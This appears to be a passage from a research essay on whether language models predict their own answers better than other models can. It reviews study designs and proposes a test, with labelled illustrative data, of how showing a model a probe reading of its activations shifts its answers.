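The choice of outside model matters because its general ability can hide an advantage for self-prediction. Suppose accuracy is the sum of the predictor's skill, the ease of predicting the target and a bonus $a$ when predictor and target are the same model. Let $A_{XY}$ be the accuracy of model X at predicting model Y. Then skill and ease cancel in

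$$a = \tfrac12\left(A_{XX} + A_{YY} - A_{XY} - A_{YX}\right)$$

For GPT-4o and Llama 70B, the formula gives a bonus of (49.4 + 48.5 − 36.6 − 31.8)/2, or about 15 percentage points, for predicting one's own answers. A Qwen model can predict Llama's answers better than Llama does even if Llama has privileged access. If Qwen's skill is 8 points higher and the bonus is 5, Qwen wins by 3 points on Llama's answers and by 13 on its own. The bonus also includes the effect of similarity that Song and colleagues identified, so only a comparison with a nearly identical model can show how much of it comes from privileged access.

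Tasks differ in how much of a model's behavior is specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the predictable variation in which subjects are hard for a model is specific to it. On evaluations of whether an AI agent follows company policy, the share was up to 97%. On the first task, a model can hardly predict itself better than outsiders can, whatever access it has to itself. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) therefore focuses on a model's arbitrary preferences, which are less likely to be predictable from general knowledge about language models.

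The clearest positive results come from models trained in self-prediction that predict a property of one short answer, which is where self-simulation should work best. The negative results mostly come from models without this training, or from questions about rates and causes that a model can't resolve by simulating one answer. Studies of planted hints are an exception because their results conflict.

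### Could the prediction reach the answer?

| Study | How the researchers obtained the outcome | Could the self-report affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | They gave the prompt alone in a separate conversation | No |
| Song and colleagues | They calculated the probabilities of the bare sentences | No |
| Blandfort and Pawar | They measured behaviour separately from the predictions | No |
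| Zeng and colleagues | They sampled answers to the original and edited prompts separately | Only when the model wrote the edit |
| Karvonen and colleagues | They asked about an earlier answer and sampled answers to the edited prompt separately | No |
| Mayne and colleagues | They collected answers to the related questions separately | Not those answers, but an explanation could affect the answer it came with |
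| Sampling-temperature studies | The experimenter set the temperature before the model wrote anything | No |
| Singh and colleagues | They computed the labels or altered the activations before the report | No |

In these studies, the model predicts its answer in one conversation and gives it in another, so it doesn't see the prediction when it answers. The prediction therefore can't affect the answer, which means the feedback function is flat and the claims are grounded in Kripke's sense, each with exactly one correct value. The studies measure how well models find that value, but they can't reveal claims with several consistent values or none.

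Training a model to predict its own answers can still change those answers, as the fixed-point problem showed. Karvonen and colleagues almost eliminated this effect by penalising a version of Qwen3-8B for behaving differently from the original in ordinary conversation. Its self-predictions then described nearly the same model that had supplied the training data. They were no more accurate than before, but the method shows that developers can train a model to predict itself without changing it much.

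A model could predict its answers perfectly when predictions and answers are in separate conversations and still be wrong when they are in the same one, just as the reading of 0.7 in the first section was accurate when hidden but too low when shown. There is less evidence about the single-conversation case. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...?*, a report on work in progress, introduces a test of whether models can tell in advance what they will answer. Mayne and colleagues randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer. In one of the tasks by Zeng and colleagues, the model writes an edit meant to change its answer, and the researchers then try the edit. The model does read its own text before answering, but the task rewards it for controlling its behaviour as much as for predicting it. In the advice experiment from the first section, models changed their answers about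 half as often when their first answer was visible.

High accuracy would be hard to interpret if the model made its prediction and gave its answer in the same context. A model that predicts "yes" or "no" at random and then repeats that prediction as its answer 95% of the time is 95% accurate, even though it had no information about its answer when it made the prediction. To detect this, a researcher has to replace the model's prediction with one the researcher chose and check whether the answer follows it.

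### A proposed test of the feedback function

The test below is a proposal, and its results are invented. It measures f for one question by telling the model that a reading puts the chance of "yes" at r, and repeating this with different values of r.

1. Choose a question that the model sometimes answers yes and sometimes no when its answers are sampled at temperature 1, such as whether chess is a sport. Ask it in 400 fresh conversations without any reading, and record the share of yeses.
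2. Train and calibrate a probe on many similar questions, using the activations at the last token of each question and the answers the model gave without a reading. Record the hidden reading for the chess question.
3. After the question, add the sentence "A reading of your activations gives a 70% chance that you will answer yes", and ask for a one-word answer. Do this in 400 fresh conversations, then repeat it with other percentages.
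4. Plot the share of yeses against the percentage shown, find where the curve crosses the diagonal, and test that value in new conversations.

The added sentence has to come after the question, because later tokens can't affect earlier activations. That way, the probe reads the same values whatever percentage the model is shown. As a control, the researcher should also test sentences that give the same percentages for something irrelevant, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, because unrelated text and numbers may affect the answer too.

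Suppose the hidden reading is 0.70, the model says yes in 70% of conversations without a reading, and the sentences about rain make no difference. The shown readings give these results:

| Shown reading r | Share of yeses f(r) | f(r) − r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.11 |

The difference in the last column changes sign between 0.8 and 1. A straight line between those two points crosses zero at

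$$r^* \approx 0.8 + 0.2 \times \frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.11} \approx 0.84$$

A reading of 0.70 is accurate if it is hidden from the model, but showing it to the model would lead the model to answer yes about 78% of the time. A reading that is shown to the model is accurate only if it is about 0.84.

The gap of 0.14 is unlikely to come from sampling error, even allowing for the error in the hidden reading. If the measured curve is too high by a small amount e, the consistent value moves up by about e/(1 − f′), where f′ is the curve's slope at the crossing point. With 400 answers, the standard error of a share near 0.84 is about 0.018. The slope is about 0.4, so the standard error of the consistent value is about 0.03. If the slope were 0.9, that standard error would be about 0.18. The researcher could then hardly locate the consistent value, but this would matter less because readings some way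 from it would still be almost correct.

A flat line at 0.70 would mean that the reading doesn't affect the model's answer, so the hidden and shown values agree. If the curve crosses the diagonal three times, the researcher should report all three values, since they can't be distinguished by accuracy. If it drops from well above the diagonal to well below it between two neighbouring readings, the researcher should test more values in between to find out whether it jumps or is only steep. Each question needs its own curve, because the average could be flat if the curves rise for half the questions and fall for the other half.

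The same design can test self-predictions. The researcher inserts "There is a 70% chance that I will say yes" as the model's own words, then varies the number to find the consistent value for this kind of sentence, which may differ from 0.84. Next, the model writes its own number before answering. If it writes 0.70, it is reporting how likely it would have been to say yes without making a prediction. If it writes the consistent value, it may have allowed for the prediction's effect on its answer. The studies that put the prediction and the answer in separate conversations can't distinguish these two abilities, because both would lead to the same prediction.

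The test's main weakness is that most of its readings are false. A model that usually says yes may not believe a reading of 0%, and might react more strongly to readings from a probe it had reason to trust. The curve therefore applies only to the level of trust the model had in the readings during the experiment. An operator who plans to show a model real readings should measure f again with the wording and the record of past accuracy that the model will see in use.
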